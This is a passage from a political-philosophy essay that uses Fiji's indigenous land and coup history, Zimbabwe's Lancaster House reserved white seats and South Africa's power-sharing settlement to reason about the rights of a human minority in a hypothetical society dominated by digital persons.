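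The status should depend on the need it protects. A law could give the right to own reserved farmland to any citizen who lives in an organic body, whatever their origin. A digital person who moved into a lab-grown body would then qualify, perhaps after five years of eating, breathing and living at human speed. Someone who uploaded would keep the right for five years, as people who leave Åland do, so that they had time to change their mind. An emulated Chamorro might keep a separate cultural claim to visit or help manage ancestral land, but not a claim to the food grown on it.

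Few digital persons might want to give up speed and backups for a body that ages, so hardly any might gain the status even if the law allowed it. If the technology became cheap and attractive, and one digital person in a hundred took a body, that would add 10 billion people who need to eat and double the demand for food. A reserve based on need could not exclude them for having once been software. It could limit how fast anyone creates new organic bodies, provided the same limit applied to human parents.

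## Fiji's indigenous people and the descendants of imported labourers

Reserving land for a people does not settle who governs their country. Indigenous Fijians own most of the land in Fiji, and for decades other citizens could not repeal the laws that protected it. Even so, men acting in the name of indigenous Fijians overthrew elected governments in 1987 and 2000 that voters of Indian descent had helped put in office. The British had brought those voters' ancestors to Fiji to work on plantations, and by the 1940s Indo-Fijians outnumbered indigenous Fijians. Humans who created digital persons to work for them could end up in a similar position.

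### How the balance of population changed

A group of high chiefs ceded Fiji to Britain in 1874. Measles killed about a quarter of the indigenous population soon afterwards, and the population kept shrinking until the 1920s. Planters wanted indigenous workers, but the first governor, Sir Arthur Gordon, thought plantation labour would break up the villages, so from 1879 he brought in workers from India. They signed five-year contracts, mostly to grow sugar cane, and could go to prison for refusing to work. They called the contract *girmit*, from the English word "agreement", and their descendants call them Girmitiyas. Horscroft (2002), in *The Politics of Ethnicity in the Fiji Islands*, reports that 62,837 had come by 1916, when the Indian government halted the system, and that about 60% stayed.

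| Census | Indigenous Fijians | Indo-Fijians |
|---|---|---|
| 1881 | 115,000 (90%) | 600 (0.5%) |
| 1911 | 87,000 (62%) | 40,000 (29%) |
| 1921 | 84,000 (54%) | 61,000 (39%) |
| 1946 | 118,000 (45%) | 120,000 (46%) |
| 1966 | 202,000 (42%) | 241,000 (51%) |
| 1986 | 329,000 (46%) | 349,000 (49%) |
| 1996 | 393,000 (51%) | 339,000 (44%) |
| 2007 | 476,000 (57%) | 314,000 (37%) |

Indo-Fijians came to outnumber indigenous Fijians in the 1940s not only through immigration but also because the indigenous population had shrunk. It fell by about 30,000 between 1881 and 1921. If it had held steady over that period and then grown at its actual rate, it would have reached about 275,000 by 1966, still well above the Indo-Fijian population.

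According to Horscroft, Indo-Fijians stopped outnumbering indigenous Fijians in 1988 because of emigration and changes in each group's growth rate. By the 2017 census there were about 289,000 Indo-Fijians, a third of the population.

Indigenous Fijians never fell much below 42% of Fiji's population. Humans in the fusion vote, with 1% of the electorate, would be far more vulnerable, so a guarantee that was excessive in Fiji might not be excessive for them.

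### Two readings of "paramount"

Gordon governed on the principle that indigenous interests were paramount. He meant it mainly as a defence against European settlers, who wanted land and cheap labour. He kept the chiefs in office and assigned 83% of the land to indigenous kin groups, which could not sell it. Indigenous leaders later traced these guarantees to the 1874 Deed of Cession. But Horscroft notes that the deed promised neither paramountcy nor indigenous ownership of unoccupied land.

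Britain promised indigenous Fijians priority, but it also promised the Indians equality. In 1875 Lord Salisbury, a government minister, assured India that labourers who completed their contracts and stayed in the colonies would be free men with "privileges no whit inferior" to those of other subjects.

Whether indigenous interests could be "paramount" while the labourers' descendants had equal rights depended on what "paramount" meant. On one reading, it protects indigenous land and custom. Villagers keep their fields and their chiefs, and the labourers' descendants have the same vote as they do. On the other reading, it gives indigenous people a right to rule, so they must hold the government because the country is theirs. Fijian distinguishes the *taukei*, the owners of the land, from the *vulagi*, visitors or guests. In this relationship, hosts may treat guests generously, but guests may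 not take control.

Many politicians took positions between the two. Norton (2009) describes a middle approach that entrenched indigenous political leadership but gave everyone else substantial representation. Fiji worked roughly this way from independence in 1970 until 1987.

The claim moved from the first reading to the second in stages. When Indian leaders demanded political equality in the 1920s, European planters invoked paramountcy to stop them, according to a history of the idea in Islands Business (2020). The planters had little interest in protecting villages, but they had found that a principle designed to restrain them could also be used against their workers. According to the same article, the principle otherwise remained protective until the middle of the century.

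When the Indo-Fijians became more numerous and the British prepared to leave, indigenous people could reasonably fear that a later government might undo the protections the colonial government had given them. Some went further and reinterpreted the cession. The indigenous scholar Asesela Ravuvu wrote in 1991 that the chiefs had entrusted the islands to Britain in the hope of governing them again one day. If so, Britain had an obligation to return the government to the chiefs' descendants.

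The argument from fear is the more serious of the two, because it applies to any group whose land rights a majority can repeal. But such a group does not have to rule if it can block the repeal, and Fiji first tried giving its indigenous people that veto.

### Guarantees in four constitutions

Fiji has had four constitutions since independence. The first three used communal seats, in which candidates and voters belong to one ethnic community. They also gave a role to the Great Council of Chiefs, an assembly that the British set up in 1876 to advise them.

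| Constitution | Elected chamber | Chiefs' nominees in the Senate | Prime minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 52 seats: 22 indigenous, 22 Indo-Fijian, 8 for others | 8 of 22 | Any community |
| 1990 | 70 seats: 37 indigenous, 27 Indo-Fijian, 5 for others, 1 for the island of Rotuma | 24 of 34 | Indigenous only |
| 1997 | 71 seats: 23 indigenous, 19 Indo-Fijian, 3 for others, 1 for Rotuma, 25 open to all | 14 of 32 | Any community |
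| 2013 | 50 seats at first, none reserved | No Senate | Any community |

Under the 1970 constitution, 27 of the 52 seats were communal, meaning that each community voted separately for its own members. Voters of all communities filled the other 25 together, although the law fixed the ethnicity of the candidates. Indo-Fijians were half the population but had only 42% of the seats. Most of the difference went to the "others", chiefly Europeans, people of part-European descent and Chinese, who had 15% of the seats with less than 5% of the population. Parliament could change the laws on indigenous land and custom only if three-quarters of each chamber agreed, including six of the chiefs' eight senators. This veto was narrow, so the government could run the schools, the budget and the sugar industry without the chiefs' permission.

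The 1990 constitution turned paramountcy into a right to rule. It made every seat communal and gave indigenous Fijians a majority of the seats, although the 1986 census had counted slightly fewer of them than Indo-Fijians. Each indigenous seat represented about 8,900 people and each Indo-Fijian seat about 12,900. Only an indigenous Fijian could become prime minister, which excluded more than half the population counted in 1986, and the chiefs chose the president.

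Fiji partly retreated from this in 1997. The new constitution opened the premiership to everyone, let voters of all communities elect 25 members together and entitled any party with at least a tenth of the seats to a share of the cabinet. Indigenous interests remained paramount, but only as a "protective principle" to stop other communities from subordinating them in negotiations. At least nine of the chiefs' 14 senators still had to approve changes to the land laws.

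A military government imposed the 2013 constitution, which put all citizens on one electoral roll and extended the name "Fijian" to everyone. It abolished the Senate, and with it the chiefs' veto. Indigenous land still cannot permanently pass to other owners, because the bill of rights forbids it. The opposition MP Viam Pillay relied on this when he argued in Parliament that the constitution already recognised indigenous land, culture and language, as The Fiji Times' *Pillay says iTaukei rights protected* reports. (iTaukei is now the official name for indigenous Fijians.)

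### The coups of 1987 and 2000

In April 1987 a coalition of the Labour Party and the mainly Indo-Fijian National Federation Party won 28 of the 52 seats. The new prime minister, Timoci Bavadra, was an indigenous Fijian, but most of his support came from Indo-Fijians. A month later Lieutenant Colonel Sitiveni Rabuka led soldiers into Parliament and removed the government. He staged a second coup in September and then declared a republic. In his authorised biography, he gave the political paramountcy of indigenous Fijians as his main motive.

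Bavadra's government could not have changed the law to take anyone's land without 39 votes in the lower house, 11 more than it had, and the agreement of six senators whom the chiefs had picked. This protection was working when Rabuka decided that it was not enough. His supporters could reply that a hostile government can do a lot of damage without passing a law, for example by neglecting indigenous schools or appointing unsympathetic officials. That would be a reason for stronger guarantees in those areas, but it falls far short of justifying a permanent majority in Parliament.

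Rabuka later became an elected prime minister and helped to negotiate the 1997 constitution. In 1999 he lost the first election held under it to Mahendra Chaudhry, the Labour Party leader, who became Fiji's first Indo-Fijian prime minister. On 19 May 2000 George Speight, a businessman, entered Parliament with armed men, including soldiers, and held Chaudhry and his colleagues hostage for 56 days. NZ Herald's *The Salient Facts*, which reproduces a judge's account, describes Speight's group as seeking indigenous supremacy and an end to the constitution's democratic provisions. The judge could not make out any specific claims beyond that.

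Horscroft attributes the coup to a wider set of interests, including defeated politicians, a faction of the army, parts of the churches and even some Indo-Fijian businesses. If she is right, ordinary villagers' fears gave some of the plotters a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do. A human veto could attract similar sponsors, such as a company that used talk of human survival to cripple a digital competitor.

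Ten days after Speight's attack, the army's commander announced that he was abrogating the constitution. In March 2001 Fiji's Court of Appeal held that the constitution remained in force. *The case that stopped a coup*, a lecture on the case, calls the decision an important landmark in the history of the common law. The government accepted the ruling and called elections, but a party that had grown out of the cabinet installed by the army won them, and Chaudhry did not return to office.

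In 2006 the army seized power again, this time from an indigenous-led government and with the stated aim of ending racial politics, so equal citizenship in Fiji also came about through a coup.

The threat to constitutional government in Fiji came from the protected community, indigenous Fijians, rather than from Indo-Fijian voters, who never overturned a constitution. By the time Horscroft wrote, indigenous Fijians made up about 99% of the armed forces, three-quarters of the police and 90% of the most senior civil servants. Even when they were outnumbered, they would have had trouble meeting Capotorti's definition of a minority, which requires a non-dominant position. Humans who controlled digital persons' off-switches could be dominant in the same way, and an election won by digital voters might then stand only if humans approved of the result.

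### What Indo-Fijians lost

Indo-Fijians' most obvious loss was the ability to change the government by voting. They helped elect two governments, and neither served a full term. Under the 1990 constitution, they could not win a majority of seats. During the crisis of 2000, mobs looted Indo-Fijian shops in the capital, and gangs attacked farming families in the countryside.

Many Indo-Fijian farmers also lost their farms when 30-year leases on indigenous land began to expire in 1997. They could not buy the land, and many owners chose not to renew the leases. The owners were within their rights, and some wanted to farm the land themselves, but families that had grown cane on the same fields for two generations had to leave with little. This is the shield reading at its most ordinary, and it still left one group dependent on another's decisions. Secure terms for tenants would have prevented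 much of the harm.

Emigration doubled after 1987, and nearly nine in ten emigrants were Indo-Fijian. Horscroft cites an estimate that more than 13% of Fiji's population had emigrated by 2001, including many skilled workers. Those who stayed also suffered economically. Income per head did not return to its 1986 level until the late 1990s, and output per head then fell by over 8% in 2000.

Digital persons could leave much faster than Indo-Fijians did, since they could send themselves to a data centre abroad in an afternoon. Humans who had relied on taxing them would still control the state, but it could no longer afford to support those humans.

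Neither community was clearly worse off to begin with, either. In a 1990–91 survey, indigenous Fijians had a lower average income, at 38 Fijian dollars per person a week compared with 50 for Indo-Fijians. But 33% of Indo-Fijian households could not meet their basic needs, compared with 28% of indigenous households, because income was more unequal among Indo-Fijians. A programme for poor households could have helped poor indigenous villagers more than reserving the premiership did, and the reservation completely excluded poor Indo-Fijian cane-cutters.

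### The bill of 2026

Rabuka became prime minister again in 2022, and his government restored the Great Council of Chiefs the following year. Changing the constitution was harder because the 2013 text required approval by three-quarters of MPs and then three-quarters of all registered voters. The Supreme Court held in August 2025 that these thresholds were too high, as International IDEA's *Supreme Court ruling lowers constitutional amendment standards* (2025) explains. The court replaced them with two-thirds of MPs and a simple majority in a referendum.

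A review commission then toured the country. Its terms of reference included indigenous rights, land, customary fishing and the role of the chiefs, according to Fiji Sun's *Constitutional Review Commission to submit final report to President* (2026). The commission received 1,220 submissions and recommended bringing back the Senate.

The government's bill would replace nearly the whole constitution. Fiji Sun's *Constitution Review 2026* (2026) sets out its main changes. Voters would elect the lower house through 33 local constituencies and 22 party-list seats. The chiefs would choose 14 of the 23 senators. The prime minister and the leader of the opposition would choose eight others, and their choices would have to reflect the country's diversity, including the descendants of the Girmitiyas. Future amendments would need two-thirds of each chamber, or three-quarters for the most protected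 clauses, but no referendum.

The chiefs would nominate 14 of the 23 senators. An amendment would need a two-thirds majority of 16, so it could not pass without at least seven of the chiefs' nominees. These nominees would make up 61% of the Senate, up from 36% in 1970. Indigenous Fijians were outnumbered then, but they are now a clear majority and can protect their land by voting, like any other majority. The safeguard would therefore return in a stronger form after the vulnerability that justified it had gone.

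The chiefs might not speak for all indigenous Fijians. When British officials wrote down Fijian custom, they relied on the high chiefs of the east and played down the west and the interior, where society was more egalitarian. Humans would face a similar problem if a council of governments or billionaires held the human veto, because most humans would have no more control over it than digital persons would.

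The bill passed its second reading on 2 October with 38 votes, three more than it needed, according to fijivillage's *Constitution Bill passes second reading with required 35 votes* (2026). Two of the governing parties, with seven MPs between them, then declined to support it in its current form. Their reasons, described in Fiji Sun's *Constitution vote hangs in balance* (2026), went beyond ethnicity. Both objected to immunity for people who had taken part in coups, and the National Federation Party also opposed the Senate. Chaudhry, still the leader of the Labour Party, called the bill "divisive" and "undemocratic".

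Rabuka refused to wait until after the next election. On 30 November Parliament agreed to sit from 14 to 18 December to consider the bill (Naimatau, 2026, *Parl't approves extra week for Constitution Amendment Bill*). If the bill passes, Fiji will hold its first national referendum.

### Responsibility for the numbers

Suppose a planter ships in a thousand workers because they are cheaper than local ones. Thirty years later, he complains that they outnumber his family and asks for extra votes to protect himself. He brought them there and profited from their numbers, so he cannot treat those numbers as a misfortune for which others must compensate him.

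Kymlicka's argument for protecting land depends on the group not having chosen its disadvantage, which is a serious difficulty for the human case. Indigenous peoples usually meet that condition easily, because nobody asked them whether they wanted settlers. But if humans create a trillion digital persons to do their work, they will have chosen to become a minority, or at least chosen something that predictably led to it.

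But people do not lose every claim by bringing trouble on themselves. A hospital treats a drunk driver who has crashed into a wall. The planter would still have a right not to starve, and his workers would be wrong to vote to cut off his water. His responsibility mainly weakens his demand for power over them. Similarly, humans who had created the majority could still object to the fusion plants, but they would have a much weaker claim to a third of the legislature.

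Britain decided to recruit labourers in India, and planters and sugar companies profited. Indigenous Fijians had no vote on the decision, though they benefited to some extent, because Indian labour spared them plantation work and Indian tenants later paid them rent. Someone who benefits from an injustice without choosing it may owe something to the people who suffered it, but cannot fairly be blamed for their presence.

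In 1975 Sakeasi Butadroka, an indigenous nationalist, asked Parliament to send all Indo-Fijians to India, with the British government paying their fares and compensating them for their property. He had a point that Britain was responsible for bringing Indian labourers to Fiji. But responsibility for importing a population does not pass to that population, and his remedy was appalling because it would have expelled people who had been born in Fiji and had done nothing wrong.

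### Whether humans resemble the planters or the villagers

As a species, humans look like the planters, because they would have built digital persons, very probably to profit from their work. However, a few thousand executives, engineers, investors and officials might make the important decisions. A farmer in Malawi would have had about as much say as a Fijian villager had in 1879, and a child born ten years after those decisions would have had none.

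This is a good reply, and I think it would settle the matter for most individuals if the only question were blame. It is weaker for citizens of the countries where the companies operated. They could have voted for limits on copying, which colonial subjects could not do, and many would have enjoyed cheaper goods and services in the meantime. Their share of the responsibility would still be small, since one vote rarely changes a policy.

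The reply also runs into a problem with group rights, because a right that belongs to all humans protects the executive who ordered the copies as well as the farmer who had never heard of them. Fiji's land laws avoided this problem because the planters were not indigenous and gained nothing from the laws. A society could not easily exclude the people responsible from a human veto, but it could make them pay, for example by taxing the firms that profited from copying and using the money to cool human cities. Digital persons would then not have to bear the cost of a problem their makers created.

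Humans might not be responsible for all trillion digital persons, either. About 38,000 labourers settled in Fiji, and most of the 241,000 Indo-Fijians of 1966 were their children and grandchildren. Nobody could blame Indo-Fijian parents for having families, but a digital person who made a thousand copies would know exactly how they would affect the next election. If humans made the first million digital persons and those million made the rest, humans could fairly say that they had not chosen to be outnumbered a hundred to one, unless they had rejected workable limits on copying because growth was good for business.

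Digital persons could object to unequal rights even though they would not exist if humans had not made them. Children also owe their existence to their parents, and parents do not get to cast their children's votes. Some humans might disagree, and point out that the labourers had lives in India that they could have continued. But a labourer had also put his thumbprint on a contract, sometimes after a recruiter had lied to him about it, whereas a digital person would not have agreed to anything.

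Blame would matter less as time passed. A human born a century after the first digital persons would be no more responsible for creating them than a villager born in 1950 was for indenture, and nearly every digital person alive by then would be innocent too, so neither could hold the other's ancestors against them. But the human's need for food and air would remain, as would the digital person's claim to an equal vote.

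## Reserved seats and group rights for a formerly ruling minority in Zimbabwe and South Africa

Humans' responsibility for creating digital persons might fade over the generations, but if people owned digital minds before those minds became citizens, humans would also have to answer for that in the early years. They would enter the mixed society as its former rulers and would probably still own most of its property. White citizens were in that position in Zimbabwe in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994.

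Zimbabwe was the British colony of Southern Rhodesia, where a white government under Ian Smith declared independence in 1965, mainly to avoid majority rule. White people made up about 5% of the population, but they held most of the seats in parliament, commanded the army and had reserved roughly half the land for themselves. In South Africa, the National Party came to power in 1948 and enforced apartheid, a system of racial separation that barred black Africans from voting for the national parliament and let them own land in only about 13% of the country.

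Dominant minorities like these can become vulnerable quickly. They lose office at the first free election and control of the army soon afterwards, but they keep their farms and companies, which become tempting targets. The law professor Amy Chua called such groups "market-dominant minorities" in *World on Fire* (2003) and warned that elections can turn a poor majority against them. Humans who owned the land and the data centres but had 1% of the votes would be in the same danger.

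### The Lancaster House terms

By 1979 Smith's side had been fighting two guerrilla movements for years. The guerrilla leaders, Robert Mugabe and Joshua Nkomo, had formed an alliance, the Patriotic Front. A deal between Smith and more moderate black politicians had produced a black prime minister, Bishop Abel Muzorewa, and a House of Assembly with 72 black and 28 white members, but the war continued. Critics complained that the white members could still block many kinds of laws.

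Britain called all the parties to Lancaster House in London that September, and they signed an agreement in December. The conference's report, *Southern Rhodesia Constitutional Conference Held at Lancaster House* (1979), includes the opening speeches. Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, said one of his government's principles was that neither the majority nor the minority should oppress the other. Nkomo asked whether any ethnic or other group could hold the rest of the people "hostage", and what would happen to the land.

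The agreement gave the new House 100 members, 80 elected by voters on a common roll and 20 by voters on a White Roll, which also included Asians and people of mixed ancestry. For seven years, Parliament could change this arrangement only by a unanimous vote of the House, so a single white member could block any change. After that, 70 votes would be enough.

A Declaration of Rights covered everyone, and the unanimity rule protected it for ten years. Its property clause let the government take under-used farmland to settle people there, but only if the government promptly paid adequate compensation, which the owner could take abroad. If the owner objected, the government also needed a court order.

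Zimbabwe's property clause was a neutral right that protected black and white owners alike, but it mainly benefited the roughly 6,000 white farmers who owned close to 40% of the country. It protected whatever people already had, including land that earlier governments had taken from Africans by force. A right to breathable air would also help biological humans more than digital persons, but it would protect something humans need.

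### How much a reserved vote weighs

Suppose a legislature has N seats and reserves a share s of them for a minority of H people. The minority then has sN/H seats per person. The majority, with D people, has (1 − s)N/D seats per person. Dividing one by the other shows how many majority votes a single minority vote is worth:

weight = [s / (1 − s)] × (D / H)

The size of the legislature cancels out. If the minority's share of the seats equals its share of the population, the weight is 1.

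The Christian Science Monitor's *Zimbabwe whites lose special political status* put the white population at 100,000 in 1987, or 1% of the total. With 99 other people for each white person, and 20% of the seats against 80%, a white vote was worth 0.25 × 99, or about 25 other votes. Including the perhaps 30,000 Asians and people of mixed ancestry who shared the White Roll lowers this to about 19. Even that is an overestimate, because the calculation is based on population instead of voters, and white families had fewer children.

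At independence in 1980, white people made up about 3% of the population, by most estimates, and had about 8 times as many seats per person as the rest of the population. That ratio roughly tripled over the next seven years because so many white people emigrated while the rules stayed the same. In the 1980 election, Nkomo's party won 20 seats with about 640,000 votes. The white population, which was probably under 250,000 including children, also had 20 seats.

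| Case, with 20% of seats reserved | Others per member of the minority | Weight of a minority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, 1980 | 32 | 8 |
| Zimbabwe, 1987 | 99 | 25 |
| 10 billion humans, 1 trillion digital persons | 100 | 25 |
| 10 billion humans, 10 trillion digital persons | 1,000 | 250 |

The weight of a human vote could change much faster than this. Suppose a constitution reserved 20% of the seats for humans when the two populations were equal. A human vote would at first be worth a quarter of a digital one. If the number of digital persons then doubled every year, the votes would have equal weight after two years. A human vote would be worth 16 digital votes after six years and 256 after ten.

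Uploading would have the same effect as emigration. If nine in ten humans in the world of the fusion vote uploaded themselves and became digital citizens, the billion who stayed biological would keep all the reserved seats, and each of their votes would count as much as about 250 others.

### Why a fixed share gets harder to defend

As digital persons multiply, a fixed share of seats gives each human vote more weight relative to a digital one, but it doesn't give humans more protection. If all the human members opposed the fusion plan, its supporters would need more than half of all the seats, and so more than 1/[2(1 − s)] of the digital seats, where s is the share reserved for humans. With 20% reserved, that is 62.5%, whether there are a hundred digital persons per human or a thousand. This is a problem for a defender of the fixed share who argues that human votes ought to count for more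 because humans become more vulnerable as they become more outnumbered.

The protection is also rather weak, since a plan that would make the Earth uninhabitable could pass if 63% of the digital members supported it. Yet humans would have a fifth of the votes on every other subject, including data-centre safety and the law on deleting backups. When digital parties were evenly matched, the human members would choose the government.

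A constitution could fix the weight of each human vote instead of the human share of seats. If each human vote always counted as 25 digital votes, humans would hold 20% of the seats with a hundred digital persons per human but only about 2.4% with a thousand. This would stop the inequality between human and digital votes from growing, but the protection would shrink as digital persons came to outnumber humans by more.

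The Lancaster House terms suggest a better design. The unanimity rule was the white members' real protection, and one white member would have been enough to use it. The other 19 seats gave white voters extra influence over everything else. If humans need to block a few specific measures, they need someone who can veto those measures rather than a fifth of the seats in the legislature.

### What happened to the white seats

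Smith's party, the Rhodesian Front, won all 20 white seats in February 1980, 14 of them unopposed. A party needed 51 of the 80 common-roll seats, almost 64%, to form a majority without white support. Mugabe's party won 57 and could govern alone. If it had won 50 or fewer, the white members could have helped to decide who governed.

The separate roll also isolated white politics, because white candidates had no reason to seek black voters' support and Mugabe's candidates had little reason to reassure white voters. In 1985 white voters again backed Smith's party, giving it 15 of their 20 seats, which infuriated Mugabe and did not help the white community's reputation.

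The unanimity rule for the seats lapsed in 1987, and the House voted to abolish the seats that August. The remaining members of Smith's party abstained, but four white independents voted in favour, which gave the government the 70 votes it needed. Under the Lancaster House terms, only the unanimity rule expired that year, although the Christian Science Monitor described the seats themselves as designed to expire then. The seats would have survived if 31 members had withheld their votes. The official text of the *Constitution of Zimbabwe* (1979) dates the amendment, the constitution's sixth, to 21 September 1987.

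By 1987 few people could have defended a rule that made one citizen's vote worth 25 of another's. But when Zimbabwe abolished the seats reserved for whites, the 80 remaining members, rather than ordinary voters, were to fill the 20 vacancies until the next election. The ruling party could therefore decide who represented white Zimbabweans. Mugabe promised to keep Parliament multiracial, but members who owe their seats to the majority's leader are unlikely to defend a minority against him. DW's *1987* (2013) notes that the government also abolished the office of prime minister that year and gave executive power to Mugabe as president. From 1990 the president filled 20 seats in Parliament by appointing 12 members and eight provincial governors.

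A digital majority could likewise keep a few seats for humans and choose which humans filled them. If a society abolished the seats reserved for humans, humans would have reason to care who took those seats afterward.

In the 1980s the Ndebele minority needed protection more than white Zimbabweans did. From 1983 an army brigade that answered to Mugabe killed thousands of civilians (common estimates range from 10,000 to 20,000), mostly in the home region of the Ndebele, who largely supported Nkomo. The Ndebele had no reserved seats, and the army ignored the Declaration of Rights, which legally protected their lives. White Zimbabweans had won special guarantees at Lancaster House because they had an army and economic power to bargain with.

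### What happened to the property clause

While the property clause was in force, the government mostly had to buy land from owners who wanted to sell. By the end of the 1980s it had resettled roughly a third of the 162,000 families it had promised to help. Drought and lack of money were partly to blame, but the clause also made land expensive for a government whose supporters had fought a war over land.

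The unanimity rule for the Declaration of Rights lapsed in April 1990. That December, Parliament replaced prompt and adequate compensation with "fair" compensation within a reasonable time. In 2000, after the government lost a referendum on a new constitution, war veterans and ruling-party supporters occupied white-owned farms, often violently, and the government let them stay. Parliament then declared that Britain, not Zimbabwe, owed the farmers compensation for the land. A 2005 constitutional amendment transferred listed farms to the state and barred their owners from challenging the transfer in court. Most of the country's roughly 4,500 white commercial farmers lost their land. In 2008 a regional tribunal held that the land programme discriminated by race and denied the owners a hearing, but Zimbabwe ignored the ruling.

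A longer guarantee would have kept most of the best farmland with a few thousand families for longer, and a government that ignored courts probably would not have obeyed a stricter clause. In *Regrouping in Defence of Minority Rights*, McDonald (1996) separates whether a minority should have a right from whether a constitution should entrench it, and faults Kymlicka for overlooking the second question. White farmers had a good claim not to be beaten, driven out or left with nothing, but that claim did not justify giving each of their representatives a veto over any change in the terms on which the state could buy land.

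A human property clause would raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. If digital persons became citizens with no savings, and humans owned nearly all the land, hardware and power stations, an entrenched right to keep existing property would leave a trillion digital persons paying rent to 10 billion humans. A clause that protected each person's home, food supply and basic income would keep humans safe without preserving the whole distribution of property.

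### The National Party's veto and the ANC's objections

South Africa's white government also wanted guarantees for the white minority. In 1989 Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned leader of the African National Congress (ANC), wrote to President P. W. Botha that negotiators would have to reconcile two demands. Black South Africans wanted majority rule in an undivided country, and white South Africans insisted on structural guarantees that majority rule would not mean black domination of whites.

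The National Party had already written a version of group rights into South Africa's 1983 constitution, which created separate chambers of parliament for white, Coloured (the official term for people of mixed ancestry) and Indian voters. Each chamber controlled its group's "own affairs", such as schools and housing, but the white chamber had more members than the other two combined. Black Africans, about three-quarters of the population, had no chamber.

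F. W. de Klerk, who succeeded Botha, released Mandela in 1990 and accepted that everyone would vote. His National Party described South Africa as a nation of minorities, none of which should dominate the others. In 1991 it proposed a shared presidency for the leaders of the three to five largest parties, who would have to agree on decisions. In an upper house, every party with enough support in a region would get the same number of that region's seats, whatever its share of the vote. The plan, a form of consociation, did not mention race. But the National Party could expect to be one of the largest parties, and under the plan a party with 20% of the vote could have blocked one with 60%.

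The ANC objected that group rights would preserve the racial categories it had fought to abolish. The state had spent decades assigning people to races, sometimes splitting families, and racial vetoes would have required it to continue. Vetoes attached to parties avoided this problem but not the ANC's other main objection, that a veto over all legislation would let the people who had gained from apartheid decide how much of it to undo. White people owned most of the land and nearly all the large companies, and changing that would take legislation.

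The ANC instead proposed a bill of rights that would protect white people as individuals. Albie Sachs, an ANC lawyer who became a judge of the Constitutional Court, recalled young activists who supported the ANC but dismissed the idea as a "bill of whites", because they thought it would mainly defend white property.

*Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (Kymlicka, 1998) supports the National Party on one point. Kymlicka argues that individual rights do not stop a majority from breaking up a minority's territory, stripping its local governments of their powers or running every school in the majority's language, because the minority's members can still vote and speak freely. He thinks national minorities need self-government, group representation and vetoes over issues that directly affect their cultural survival. Afrikaners, the white descendants of mainly Dutch settlers, could have used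 this argument to defend Afrikaans-language schools, but it would not have given them a veto over taxes or land reform.

Kymlicka adds that putting minority rights above human rights would be an equally serious mistake. The apartheid government did this when it denied most of the population the vote while claiming to protect the separate development of each people.

### The South African settlement

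The negotiations broke down in May 1992, partly over how large a majority an elected assembly would need to adopt a new constitution. Later that year Joe Slovo, a leading communist in the ANC alliance, proposed that the ANC offer compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years. He reasoned that the ANC had not defeated its enemy. The ANC accepted the idea, and the two sides agreed on an interim constitution in late 1993.

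South Africa's interim constitution reserved no seats and gave no racial group a veto. Any party with at least 20 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly (5%) could claim a proportionate number of cabinet posts. Any party with at least 80 seats (20%) could name a deputy president. If fewer than two parties reached 80, the two largest would each name one. Ministers were supposed to seek consensus, but the majority could decide if they failed. The arrangement was to last until 1999.

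In the 1994 election the ANC won 252 seats, the National Party 82 and the mainly Zulu Inkatha Freedom Party 43. De Klerk became a deputy president, and the National Party received six cabinet posts. The party found that the majority could outvote it in cabinet as well as in parliament. De Klerk withdrew it from the government in 1996, three years early, after the final constitution left out permanent power-sharing.

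White people made up little more than a tenth of the population, so the National Party could hardly have won a fifth of the seats with their votes alone. Many Coloured voters also supported the party and helped it win Western Cape province. A white roll would have guaranteed white voters seats, but it would also have removed the party's reason to seek Coloured voters' support. Humans might get more from a party that appealed to both humans and digital persons than from 20 reserved seats.

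The thresholds would not help a party that only humans supported, however. If every human in the world of the fusion vote supported one party and no digital person did, that party would win 1% of the seats, short of the 5% needed to enter the cabinet. South Africa could protect its former rulers with neutral rules partly because there were so many of them.

South Africa's final constitution, in force since 1997, contains a bill of rights that courts can enforce against Parliament. If the state takes property, the owner is entitled to just and equitable compensation. This need not be the market price, because courts must also consider how the owner acquired the property and what the state invested in it. Members of any cultural, religious or linguistic community may enjoy their culture, practise their religion and use their language together, provided they respect everyone else's rights. The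 constitution also set up a commission to promote such communities and permits a law recognising a community's self-determination within a territory.

These provisions are open to Zulus, Muslims and Afrikaans speakers alike. More than half of native Afrikaans speakers are not white, so protecting the language is not the same as protecting a race. The protection also does not override equality. In 2017 the Constitutional Court allowed the University of the Free State to stop offering parallel classes in Afrikaans, because these had led to white and black students sitting in separate rooms.

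A mixed society could copy this approach for the cultural part of the human claim. Any community could run its own schools or festivals, and digital persons who loved Hungarian poetry or Catholic ritual could join the humans who did, so no registrar would have to decide who was human. The approach is less useful for physical needs, because humans cannot protect the atmosphere by forming an association.

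### Kymlicka's condition

White South Africans were few enough to lose every election, and they had a distinct culture that many of them wanted to keep. If those facts alone justified special rights, the National Party would have had a strong case. In *Restriciones internas y protecciones externas*, an excerpt from the Spanish edition of *Multicultural Citizenship*, Kymlicka accepts that external protections can cause injustice between groups, since one group may be pushed aside or segregated to keep another distinct, and he notes that critics often cite apartheid. He answers that such protections need not cause injustice, because special representation, land claims and language rights can put groups on a more equal footing by making the smaller one less vulnerable to the larger.

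On this account, an external protection is legitimate only if it reduces inequality between the groups. White South Africans under apartheid had no cultural disadvantage to correct. The state used their two languages, funded their schools far more generously than black schools and kept most of the land for them. Reserving more for them increased the inequality, so apartheid fails the condition.

For humans, the result would depend on when they made the claim and what they asked for. While humans owned the digital persons, almost any exclusive right would add to their advantage. After a transfer of power they might be rich but easily outvoted, so each claim would need to be judged separately. A veto over heating the atmosphere would correct a real weakness, since wealthy humans are as unable as poor ones to breathe at ruinous temperatures, but a rule that only humans could own power stations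 would add to an advantage they already had.

Kymlicka warns that while a society puts off discussing a minority's rights, the minority may become too weak to use them even if it gets them, and that majorities know this. Humans would therefore want their guarantees early, but they would still be the dominant group then, so the guarantees would fail his condition. A constitution could avoid this by having a guarantee take effect only when a certain event happens. For example, a human veto over planetary heating could begin on the day humans handed over the off-switches, so that they never held both powers at once.

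### Remedies for a disadvantaged majority

South Africa's constitution also permits special measures for the majority. Its equality clause allows laws designed to protect or advance people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. Black South Africans won political power in 1994 but did not acquire land, savings or professional training with it. The Lancaster House terms had made a similar but smaller allowance by letting Zimbabwe's president direct the public service to aim for suitable representation of all groups.

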